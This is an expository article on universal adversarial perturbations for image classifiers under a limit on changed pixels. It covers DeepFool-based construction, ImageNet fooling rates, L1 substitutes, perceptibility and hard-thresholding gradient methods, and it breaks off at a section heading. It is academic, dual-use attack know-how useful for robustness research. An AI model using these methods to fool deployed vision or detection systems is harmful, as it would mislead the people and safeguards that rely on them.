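# Universal adversarial perturbations under the L0 norm

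## Universal perturbations and how they were first computed

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change, computed once, that makes an image classifier alter its answer on most of the images to which an attacker adds it. In the original, dense form of the attack, the perturbation can change every pixel, but only by amounts that people barely notice. A later, sparse form, derived from the dense one, changes only a few pixels, at the same positions in every image. This restriction is usually expressed as a limit on the L0 norm, the number of nonzero entries in the perturbation.

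### Images, labels and boundaries

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture holds three of them (red, green and blue), and in the usual 8-bit format each runs from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore amounts to 150,528 numbers, which together form a single vector $x$, a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier is a function $c$ from such points to labels. A neural network typically computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every class $j$ and returns the class with the highest score:

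$$c(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x).$$

Points with the same label form a region, and two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two leading scores tie. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector $r$ that moves an image $x$ across a boundary, so that $c(x+r) \neq c(x)$, even though a person would still recognise the same picture.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations in deep networks by minimising the Euclidean length of $r$ while requiring the classifier to return a chosen wrong label and every pixel value to stay within its legal range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but they succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise did far less damage than these perturbations. On handwritten digits with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes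 with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left about half of them correctly classified. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, on which the network gives the wrong output.

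In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter, starting with a linear score $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no entry may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from setting $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It equals $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of entries even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Neural networks are close enough to linear that the same method works with the gradient of the training loss in place of $w$. One such step, no larger than the smallest increment of an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the direction of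 a perturbation matters more than the exact starting point, so perturbations should carry over from one clean image to another. This is the idea of universality, though no one computed a perturbation for a whole collection of photographs until two years later.

### What the attacker can read

Computing the gradient in that recipe requires knowing the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows them and can compute how each score responds to each pixel value. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and justifies this strong assumption as a test against the worst case.

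In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most submit images and read the output. Some systems return confidence scores, which an attacker can use to estimate gradients. Others return only the label, which makes the search harder. The attacker can also compute a perturbation on a model they can inspect and use it against another, which is called a transfer attack. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For example, the attacker might know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

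### The formal definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, put the idea of a single reusable change into precise form. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented the work at a leading computer vision conference in 2017, and later papers usually cite it by that year. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which natural images come. A vector $v$ is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

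$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(c(x+v) \neq c(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation small by limiting its $L_p$ norm, $\|v\|_p$, to a value $\xi$ that the attacker chooses. For $p=2$ the norm is Euclidean length, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change in any single entry. In the second condition, $\delta$ is the largest share of images whose label may stay the same, so with $\delta = 0.2$ the label must change on at least 80% of images. The vector $v$ is the same for every image $x$, whereas an image-specific attack computes a new vector for each one.

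Researchers cannot compute the probability over all natural images, so they estimate it with the fooling rate, the share of images in a finite set whose predicted label changes when $v$ is added. The fooling rate compares the classifier's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, so an attacker can measure it on unlabelled photographs. An image therefore counts as fooled even when the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction. The attack success rate does require true labels, because it counts only images that the classifier got right before the perturbation.

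Not all papers define the fooling rate the same way. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the percentage of adversarial images on which the prediction is incorrect. The two definitions can give quite different results. With a perturbation of zero, a version of GoogLeNet with an ordinary error rate of 31.3% would have a fooling rate of 31.3% under the survey's definition and 0% under the original one.

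### The algorithm, step by step

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues takes a set of $m$ images, a norm limit $\xi$ and a target fooling rate $1-\delta$. It starts from $v = 0$ and goes through the images one at a time.

1. Take the next image $x_i$ and add the current $v$. If the label already differs from the label of the clean image, move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that sends $x_i + v$ over the nearest decision boundary.
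3. Add the push to the running perturbation.
4. If the sum now exceeds the norm limit, replace it with the closest vector that respects the limit.
5. At the end of each pass, compute the fooling rate over the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target; otherwise begin another pass.

Step 2 is itself a small algorithm, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had designed for image-specific attacks. With two classes and a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$, and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

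$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

With many classes, each rival class $j$ has its own boundary with the current class. If $g_j$ is the gap between the two scores and $w_j$ is the gradient of their difference, the distance to that boundary is $|g_j| / \|w_j\|_2$, and the algorithm moves toward the nearest boundary. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool treats them as flat around the current point, takes a step, recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the DeepFool paper multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 in its experiments to cross it. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

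Step 4 projects the perturbation onto the norm ball, the set of vectors of size at most $\xi$. For $p=2$ it shrinks any vector longer than $\xi$ to length $\xi$. For $p=\infty$ it clips each entry to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$. The method needs several passes because projection can undo part of a push, and a push computed for one image can return an earlier image to its original label. Shuffling the images differently gave clearly different perturbations for the same network, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 (identical vectors would give 1).

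The algorithm computes each push from the image with the current $v$ already added. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead summed the separate image-specific perturbations and scaled the sum to the same length, the fooling rate was far lower.

### Results on ImageNet

They fitted perturbations on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used for fitting. They limited the perturbation's size to $\xi = 10$ in the $L_\infty$ norm and $\xi = 2000$ in the $L_2$ norm. An average image has an $L_\infty$ norm of about 250 and an $L_2$ norm of about 50,000, so each limit was about 4% of the image's norm.

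| Network | Fooling rate, $L_\infty$ limit | Fooling rate, $L_2$ limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

For comparison, random vectors with the same $L_2$ length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images. A perturbation fitted to only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

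The perturbations also transferred to other networks, but with lower fooling rates. Across all pairs of different networks, the $L_\infty$ fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 had a fooling rate above 53% on each of the other five networks. Retraining VGG-F for five more rounds on a mixture of clean and perturbed images lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation from 93.7% to 76.2%, but repeating the retraining did not lower it further.

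All of these numbers come from standard networks published by 2016, so they are weak evidence of how a current classifier would perform. They did establish that the effect exists on a large and varied set of photographs, which had been in doubt.

### Cheap to apply, hard to construct

Once $v$ has been computed, attacking a new image only requires adding $v$ to it. The attacker needs no gradients, queries or further optimisation, and does not need to know in advance which image will come. *CD-UAP* (2020), which extends universal perturbations to chosen classes, says their practical advantage is that they can be computed in advance. NIST also lists a universal attack outside the image domain, which researchers demonstrated against a commercial malware detector made by Cylance.

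Computing the perturbation is slow because, in the worst case, each pass runs DeepFool once per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported 0.5 to 0.8 seconds per ImageNet image on a modest 2015 graphics card, so a pass over 10,000 images would take roughly 1.4 to 2.2 hours. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) still lists the amount of computation as the method's main drawback, while noting that one universal perturbation takes less computation than many image-specific ones.

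A universal perturbation also has to be larger than an image-specific one, because a single vector has to work on images that lie in different regions and need pushes in different directions. DeepFool's image-specific perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet, so the universal perturbation, at 4%, is roughly 15 to 20 times as large. In the simplest case, with two classes and a linear score, adding $v$ shifts every image's score by the same amount $w^\top v$. A positive shift carries images of the negative class over the boundary but moves images of the positive class further from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that a fixed vector can therefore fool the classifier on only half the images if the classes are balanced.

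With 1,000 classes, a perturbation that pushed every image towards one label would fail only on images that already had that label. Something similar seems to happen in practice, as GoogLeNet tended to give perturbed images one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had specified beforehand. The boundaries around different photographs also had related orientations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions of the smallest perturbations that changed each image's label, for many images, and extracted the 100 directions that captured most of their variation. A random vector built from those 100 directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a wholly random vector. Finding a universal perturbation is therefore partly a matter of finding this shared subspace and partly of choosing a good vector within it.

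Later methods search for the perturbation differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists several, including one that replaces DeepFool with projected gradient descent (repeated gradient steps, each followed by a projection), one that uses the derivatives of a network's inner layers, and Fast Feature Fool, which needs no images. Evolutionary search, which breeds and selects candidate perturbations, is still less common. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) proposes one such method.

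### Why counting pixels was a new problem

The 2016 definition covers $L_p$ norms with $p$ of at least 1, and the experiments used only $p=2$ and $p=\infty$. DeepFool's formulas for other norms have the same lower limit. A cap on the number of changed pixels falls outside that range, and the algorithm would have to be modified to handle it. Each DeepFool step is a combination of gradients, which are generally nonzero at nearly every pixel, so a single step would exceed the cap. Smaller steps would not help, because the cap counts every changed pixel regardless of the size of the change.

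For $p \ge 1$ the allowed perturbations form a convex set, so the average of any two allowed vectors is also allowed. This is not true when the limit is on the number of changed pixels. If two perturbations each change ten pixels at different positions, their average changes twenty. An attacker who combined pushes from many images, each restricted to that image's ten best pixels, would soon alter most of the picture. Early pixel-limited attacks avoided this problem because they could change different pixels in each image. Akhtar and colleagues describe two of them, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, which modifies the few pixels with most influence on the prediction, and the one-pixel attack, which works mainly on small images. A sparse universal perturbation must use the same positions and values for every image.

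## What a limit on the number of changed pixels permits

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the measure. Write it as a vector $v$ with one entry $v_i$ for every colour value in the image. The four usual measures are

$$\|v\|_0 = \#\{i : v_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, whereas L0 only counts them.

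L0 is not a true norm. A true norm doubles when every entry of the vector doubles, but the L0 count stays the same, so changing ten entries by 2 levels and changing ten by 200 both give 10. L0 does meet the other requirements, since it is zero only for the zero vector and the count for a sum of two vectors never exceeds the sum of their counts. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), which presents an image-specific L0 attack, calls it a "(pseudo) norm".

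### Pixels or colour values

Papers differ in what they count. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. For an image with $d$ pixels, where $v_{ij}$ is the change to colour channel $j$ of pixel $i$, this gives

$$\|v\|_{0,\text{pixels}} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}[v_{ij} \neq 0].$$

Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately. A 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, then has 3,072 values that an attacker can change, rather than 1,024 pixels. A limit of 24 colour values allows the attacker to change one channel in each of 24 pixels, or all three channels in 8 pixels. A limit of $k$ pixels therefore allows up to three times as many colour values to change as a limit of $k$ colour values.

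Papers do not always make clear whether they count pixels or colour values. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) set their budget at 5% of the pixels, which is 2,509 for a 224 by 224 image. But their pseudocode multiplies the starting budget by the number of colour channels, which suggests that the 2,509 are colour values. If so, the perturbation changes 1.7% of the colour values and touches at most 5% of the pixels.

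### Why amplitude needs its own limit

An L0 limit restricts where an attacker can make changes but not how large they are. For a classifier with a linear score, this would make the problem trivial. If the score has to move by $g$ to cross the boundary, changing a single entry with weight $w_i$ by $g/w_i$ is enough, provided that $w_i$ is not zero and the entry can take any value. Real pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, which rules out such extreme changes. Many attacks also add a tighter amplitude bound $\beta$. The sparse universal problem is then to find one $v$ such that

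$$\|v\|_{0,\text{pixels}} \le k, \qquad \|v\|_\infty \le \beta, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(c(\psi(x+v)) \neq c(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\psi$ brings the perturbed image back into the legal range.

Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability*, use nearly this formulation, but fix the number of changed pixels exactly and maximise the number of fooled images. They raise the amplitude bound as the number of changed pixels falls. With 5,000 pixels or more, each colour value may change by up to 10 levels. The bound rises to 20 for 1,000 pixels, 30 for 100 pixels and 128 for 10 pixels.

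A pixel count therefore means little without the amplitude of the changes. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *SparseFool*, show the trade-off between the two for an image-specific attack. In one of their pictures, the attack changed 0.227% of the pixels when each value could move by up to 255 levels, 1.058% when the bound was 30, and 4.296% when it was 10. On a 224 by 224 image, these shares would be about 114, 531 and 2,156 pixels. From a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, Modas and colleagues conclude that the number of pixels hardly falls once the bound exceeds about 25 levels. That seems too strong, because relaxing the bound from 30 to 255 cut the count by a factor of nearly five in both of the pictures for which they print percentages.

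### A worked example

Two perturbations of a 224 by 224 colour image correspond to the extremes of the settings that Ghosh and colleagues used. One changes 10 pixels by 128 levels in every channel, and the other changes every pixel by 10 levels in every channel. We assume for now that no value leaves the legal range.

The sparse perturbation has 30 nonzero entries, so its L1 norm is $30 \times 128 = 3{,}840$ and its L2 norm is $128\sqrt{30} \approx 701$. The dense one has 150,528 nonzero entries, an L1 norm of 1,505,280 and an L2 norm of $10\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}880$.

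A further measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, expresses how close two images are on average. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all $N$ colour values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{\|v\|_2^2}{N}.$$

The unit is the decibel, and higher values mean closer images. The MSE is $30 \times 128^2 / 150{,}528 \approx 3.27$ for the sparse perturbation and 100 for the dense one.

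| Measure | 10 pixels changed by 128 | All pixels changed by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed pixels | 10 | 50,176 |
| L0, colour values | 30 | 150,528 |
| L1 | 3,840 | 1,505,280 |
| L2 | 701 | 3,880 |
| L∞ | 128 | 10 |
| PSNR | 43.0 dB | 28.1 dB |

The sparse perturbation is smaller than the dense one on every measure except L∞, where it is almost 13 times as large. It would satisfy the L2 limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set in 2016 but exceed their L∞ limit of 10, while the dense perturbation would do the opposite.

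The L1 row also indicates how hard a sparse attack is. If the score is linear and the signs are well chosen, the score shifts by the L1 norm times the average weight of the changed entries. The dense perturbation's L1 norm is 392 times as large, so the ten chosen pixels would need an average weight 392 times that of the whole image to have the same effect. A sparse attack can therefore work only if the classifier is unusually sensitive to a few positions, or if a much smaller shift is enough to change the label.

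For images of a fixed size, PSNR restates the L2 norm, so it adds no information about where the changes are. The 43 dB in the table is for perturbations at the full amplitude bound. Ghosh and colleagues report about 65 dB for their 10-pixel perturbations, which implies much smaller changes than the bound allowed.

### The shape of the allowed set

In three dimensions, the vectors with at most one nonzero entry form the three coordinate axes, and those with at most two form the three coordinate planes. Similarly, in a color image, each choice of $k$ pixels, called the support, gives a subspace with $3k$ dimensions, and the L0 limit allows any perturbation in the union of these subspaces. An amplitude bound restricts the perturbations in each subspace to a box.

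Inside any one box, the attacker can use ordinary methods, because the box is convex. The difficulty lies in choosing the box. The number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 50,176 is

$$\binom{50{,}176}{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{40}.$$

Trying every support at a billion per second would take about $9 \times 10^{23}$ years, not counting the search for the best colour values on each one. Moving gradually from one support to another is also awkward, because the allowed set is not convex and the vectors in between usually change too many pixels.

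A gradient method gets no guidance from the number of changed pixels, because that number drops only when the change to a pixel reaches exactly zero. Modas and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues both note that minimising L0 is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance efficiently. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so approximate methods can still find good perturbations for particular networks. Returning a vector to the allowed set, for instance, is easy, because it only requires keeping the largest entries and setting the rest to zero (hard thresholding).

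With one image and a linear score, even choosing the support is easy, because the attacker can rank the colour values by how far each could move the score and take the top ones. A universal perturbation has to move each of many images across a boundary, and the ranking may differ from image to image. The universal problem is combinatorial because the attacker has to combine these rankings into one support.

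### L1 as a substitute

The usual workaround is to limit or minimise the L1 norm instead. The L1 norm is convex, and minimising it tends to produce vectors with many exact zeros. Suppose a linear score has weights 3 and 4 on two colour values and must increase by 12. The change with the smallest L2 norm is $(1.44, 1.92)$, which alters both values. The change with the smallest L1 norm is $(0, 3)$, which alters only the value with the larger weight.

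The L1 limit also has a geometric justification. The smallest convex set that contains every vector with at most $n$ nonzero entries, none larger than $\beta$ in magnitude, is the set of vectors with an L1 norm of at most $n\beta$ and the same limit on each entry. This set is much easier to search, but it also contains vectors that are not sparse. In the worked example, an L1 limit of 3,840 would allow every colour value in the image to change by about 0.026 levels.

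L1 perturbations can fail when pixel values must stay in their legal range. If the second value in the small example can rise by only 1 before it reaches 255, clipping cuts the change from 3 to 1 and leaves the score 8 short of the boundary. Modas and colleagues measured this effect using an L1 version of DeepFool on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. It fooled the network on almost 100% of the images while changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 in a 224 by 224 image. After they clipped the results to the range from 0 to 255, the fooling rate fell to 13%. Clipping at every step of the algorithm did not help. Dense perturbations rarely have this problem because most of their changes are small enough to stay within the range.

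SparseFool deals with the limit by changing one colour value at a time. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat and repeats with a new estimate until the label changes. In each round, it picks the value with the largest weight and changes it by the amount needed to reach the flat surface. If the value reaches the end of its range first, SparseFool sets it aside and moves on to the next largest weight. In the small example, it would raise the second value by 1 and then the first by 2.67. On VGG-16, this method restored a 100% fooling rate while changing a median of 0.18% of the pixels, roughly five times the share the unclipped attack needed.

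The L1 method can also miss much sparser solutions. On a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, against 0.15% for the one-pixel attack, which searches over pixel positions directly. SparseFool took 0.34 seconds per image, and the one-pixel attack took 102.7 seconds. They chose speed over sparsity, which is reasonable for large images, where searching directly requires a great deal of computation.

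A different substitute follows L0 more closely. Cinà and colleagues replace the count with

$$\hat{\ell}_0(v) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{v_i^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.001 for colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 then contributes 0.996 to the sum, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The function is smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradient, although it leaves many tiny changes that a separate step has to set to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, this method left 76.5% of the test images misclassified with at most 24 changed colour values. SparseFool managed 18.7%. These are image-specific results, but they suggest that L1 can be a poor guide to how few changes an attack needs.

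Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how far L1 attacks rely on sparsity by keeping the L1 budget fixed and limiting how much each colour value could change. In all 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, a limit of at most 32 levels preserved at least 95% of the original attack success. The effective number of changed values, a measure that gives small changes less weight, nearly tripled in the median case. An L1 attack with a low amplitude bound may therefore spread its changes widely, so reporting only an L1 budget does not show that the perturbations are sparse.

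The same experiments confirm that the attacker should build the limits into the search. For one attack on CIFAR-10, clipping the finished perturbations to 16 levels gave a success rate of 3.8%, while optimising under that limit from the start gave 91.9%. Clipping alone discards whatever falls outside the limits. Shirian and colleagues probably succeeded where clipping inside DeepFool had failed because they let the attack move its remaining budget to other colour values.

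### Whether people can see the changes

Papers on sparse attacks often argue that changing fewer pixels makes the attack harder to see. Ghosh and colleagues say that limiting the number of changed pixels generally makes perturbations imperceptible, although they enlarge those pixels in their figures so readers can find them. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) reports that few or none of the changed pixels are noticeable in its attack on small CIFAR-10 pictures, and that changing several pixels can look as good as changing one, or better.

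PSNR is weak evidence that a perturbation is hard to notice, because it averages the error over the whole image. The sparse perturbation in the worked example changes ten pixels by half the brightness range and has a PSNR of 43 dB. Changing every colour value by 1.8 levels would give the same PSNR, and hardly anyone would notice. The ten changed pixels, however, could appear as dots, particularly against a clear sky.

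Modas and colleagues describe the high-magnitude pixels produced by earlier sparse attacks as "quite perceptible", but say that their own sparsest perturbations are either imperceptible or easy to ignore, and that the noise becomes more visible as more pixels change. These descriptions are compatible, because a viewer can overlook one odd pixel even if it is plainly visible to anyone who looks for it. Croce and Hein call the changes in their example photograph clearly visible, even though the attack, which had no amplitude bound, changed only 0.04% of the pixels. These judgements rest on a few printed examples, so they do not establish how often a viewer would notice the changes.

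An amplitude bound helps, but not everywhere in the picture. In the same photograph, Croce and Hein found that an attack with a uniform bound, changing 2.7% of the pixels, was still clearly visible. Almost any change shows in an area of even colour, while a much larger one can disappear in grass or fur. They propose a separate limit for each pixel, which depends on its surroundings. For each colour value, the method computes the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, does the same for the two vertical neighbours, and takes the square root of the smaller result. Calling this $\sigma_{ij}$, the new value has to be

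$$y_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i \sigma_{ij})\,x_{ij}, \qquad |\lambda_i| \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. In an area of even colour $\sigma_{ij}$ is zero and the pixel cannot change. The same is true along a clean horizontal or vertical edge, where an altered pixel would stand out. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\sigma_{ij} = 0.2$, and with $\kappa = 0.4$ the value can change by up to 8%. All three channels share the same $\lambda_i$, so the change mostly affects brightness rather than hue.

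Croce and Hein report that, with these limits, their attack changed 2.7% of the pixels in the example photograph without any visible trace, but the limits made the attack considerably weaker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their best attack without the limits reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels per image. The best attack with the limits reduced accuracy only to 27.6%, even though it could change up to 100 pixels.

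A universal attacker cannot use this solution, because the limits depend on the image. The same pixel position can show fur in one photograph and sky in another, and a fixed perturbation has to make the same change in both.

Kuvshinova and colleagues defend visible changes differently, arguing that damaging a few pixels hardly affects the meaning of a picture, so a person would still give it the same label. They therefore drop the requirement that the norm be small and allow changes of the full 255 levels at up to 5% of the pixels. The PSNR before clipping would be about 13 dB if all three channels of those pixels changed this much, and about 18 dB if only one channel per pixel did. Both are well below the 28 dB of the dense perturbation in the worked example, so a sparse attack does not necessarily stay closer to the original image, even when measured by PSNR, which favours it.

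The argument about meaning is sound, since people can easily recognise a dog through a scattering of coloured dots, and a classifier that cannot has a weakness. But it does not show that the changes are invisible. An attack needs its changes to go unnoticed only if it has to get past a human inspector. Kuvshinova and colleagues acknowledge that such large changes stand out as outliers, which gives a defender something to look for.

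Spreading the changes out may even hide them better. In an ImageNet test by Shirian and colleagues, limiting each change to 4 levels under a fixed L1 budget reduced the median distance between the clean and attacked images by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. Both measures use neural networks to approximate perceived similarity. Shirian and colleagues caution that lower scores do not prove that people would miss the changes.

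### What a fixed perturbation loses

An image-specific attack can change the pixels that matter in each image. Modas and colleagues found that, in ImageNet pictures of animals, SparseFool's changes clustered around important areas such as the head. A universal perturbation changes the same positions in every image, wherever the head is, so those positions must affect the classifier whatever they cover.

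A universal perturbation also has to fix the direction of each change in advance. Any colour value from 0 to 255 can move at least 128 levels in one direction, so an image-specific attacker can always change it by 128, though the direction with enough room may not be the useful one. A universal perturbation that adds 128 has its full effect only on values up to 127. It can raise a bright value of 240 by only 15 before the value is clipped at 255. If all values were equally common, the average increase would be about 96 levels, a loss of one quarter. Under the same assumption, adding 10 would give an average increase of 9.8, a loss of about 2%. Clipping therefore reduces the large changes of a sparse universal perturbation proportionally much more than the small changes of a dense one.

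The actual change thus varies between images even though $v$ does not:

$$\psi(x+v)_i - x_i = \min\big(\max(v_i, -x_i),\; 255 - x_i\big).$$

The change to a pixel can also be zero, for example when the perturbation adds brightness to a pixel that is already white, so an image may end up with fewer than $k$ changed pixels. This formula assumes that $\psi$ clips values to the legal range. Ghosh and colleagues' general description of $\psi$ also allows scaling, which could undermine the pixel limit because rescaling a whole image to fit that range would alter nearly every pixel.

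### Adding a value or replacing the pixel

The attacker can avoid the loss with a replacement attack, which sets the pixel to a fixed value $c_i$ in every image instead of adding $v_i$ to it. The result is always legal, and the size of the change depends on the original value.

| Original value | Add 128, then clip | Replace with 255 | Replace with 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +128 | +235 | −20 |
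| 128 | +127 | +127 | −128 |
| 240 | +15 | +15 | −240 |

Replacing a value with 255 raises it at least as much as adding any positive amount and clipping. Values that are already bright still change little, but if all values are equally common, the average change is 127.5 levels, compared with 96 for adding 128. The two methods are identical at the largest amplitude because, after clipping, adding 255 turns every value into 255 and subtracting 255 turns every value into 0. So if Kuvshinova and colleagues clip their images, their full-strength perturbation overwrites the colour values it is applied to.

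Croce and Hein's image-specific attack can run with or without an amplitude bound. Without one, it sets each channel of a changed pixel to either 0 or 255, which gives eight possible colours. Trying all eight at each of 50,176 pixels means testing 401,408 versions of the image before combining any changes. With an amplitude bound $\epsilon$, the attack adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ in each channel and clips the result where necessary.

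Replacing pixel values fits the physical examples better than adding a fixed amount to them. Croce and Hein compare an L0 attack to failed pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen, all of which hide what was there before. A fixed addition is easier to imagine as an edit to a digital file. Strictly speaking, replacement falls outside the 2016 definition of a universal perturbation, because the vector added differs from image to image, even though the attacker chooses the positions and colours only once.

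## Gradient steps that keep only the largest entries

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can search for the positions and values of a sparse universal perturbation at the same time. Let $\ell_i(v)$ be the classifier's loss on image $i$ after the attacker adds $v$, with higher values for worse predictions. For $n$ images and a budget of $k$ nonzero entries, the problem is

$$\max_v\; F(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(v) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_0 \le k.$$

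The method uses the average loss in place of the fooling rate, which has no useful gradient because it changes only in jumps, when an image crosses a decision boundary.

### From gradient ascent to hard thresholding

Ordinary gradient ascent adds $\alpha \nabla F(v)$ to the perturbation, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and so changes nearly every entry. To find the best step that respects the budget, approximate the loss near the current $v$ by

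$$F(z) \approx F(v) + \nabla F(v)^\top (z-v) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|z-v\|_2^2.$$

The last term penalises long steps, for which the linear part is unreliable. Completing the square turns the right-hand side into a constant minus $\frac{1}{2\alpha}\|z-u\|_2^2$, where $u = v + \alpha\nabla F(v)$ is the result of the ordinary step. The best choice is therefore the vector closest to $u$ among those with at most $k$ nonzero entries. Setting an entry $u_i$ to zero adds $u_i^2$ to the squared distance, so the attacker should keep the $k$ entries of largest magnitude. If $H_k$ stands for this hard thresholding, the update is

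$$v_{t+1} = H_k\big(v_t + \alpha \nabla F(v_t)\big).$$

Iterative hard thresholding alternates gradient steps with truncation, which keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Kuvshinova and colleagues use the same truncation in a different search, a power iteration on a hidden layer's response.

With an amplitude bound $\beta$, the attacker keeps the same $k$ entries and then clips them to the range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. If the budget counts pixels instead of colour values, the attacker ranks pixels by the Euclidean length of their three channel values. A pixel with values (3, 3, 3) has a length of about 5.2, so it ranks above one with values (5, 0, 0), which has a length of 5.

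The closest sparse vector may not be unique. Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues give the example of (3, 1, 1) with $k=2$ in *Probabilistic iterative hard thresholding for sparse learning* (2025). Both (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) are at distance 1, so the program needs a rule for breaking ties.

Exact ties are rare in real gradients, but near ties cause similar problems. The vectors (3, 1.01, 1) and (3, 1, 1.01) are 0.014 apart, but keeping only the two largest entries of each gives (3, 1.01, 0) and (3, 0, 1.01), which are 1.43 apart. A tiny error in the gradient can therefore greatly change the perturbation. Projection onto a convex set, such as an L1 or L2 ball, never moves two vectors further apart.

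### Averaging before ranking

Consider a classifier with three input pixels, a budget of one pixel, and two images whose loss gradients at $v=0$ are

$$\nabla \ell_1 = (4, 1, 3), \qquad \nabla \ell_2 = (-4, 1, 3).$$

For either image alone, the first pixel is the best choice. Raising it by one unit adds about 4 to the loss on the first image, and lowering it by one unit does the same for the second. But a universal perturbation has to move the pixel in the same direction in both images, so the increase in loss on one image cancels the decrease on the other. The average gradient is (0, 1, 3), so hard thresholding selects the third pixel, and raising that pixel by one unit adds about 3 to the loss on each image.

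The attacker has to average the gradients before thresholding them. Thresholding each gradient separately would give (4, 0, 0) and (−4, 0, 0), which average to zero. Averaging the absolute values would give (4, 1, 3) and wrongly select the first pixel.

The example also shows that a change can raise the average loss more but fool fewer images. Suppose each image changes its label only when its loss rises by at least 3.5. Raising the first pixel by one unit would fool one of the two images, while raising the third would fool neither, even though it gives the higher average loss.

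### Why small batches make the ranking unstable

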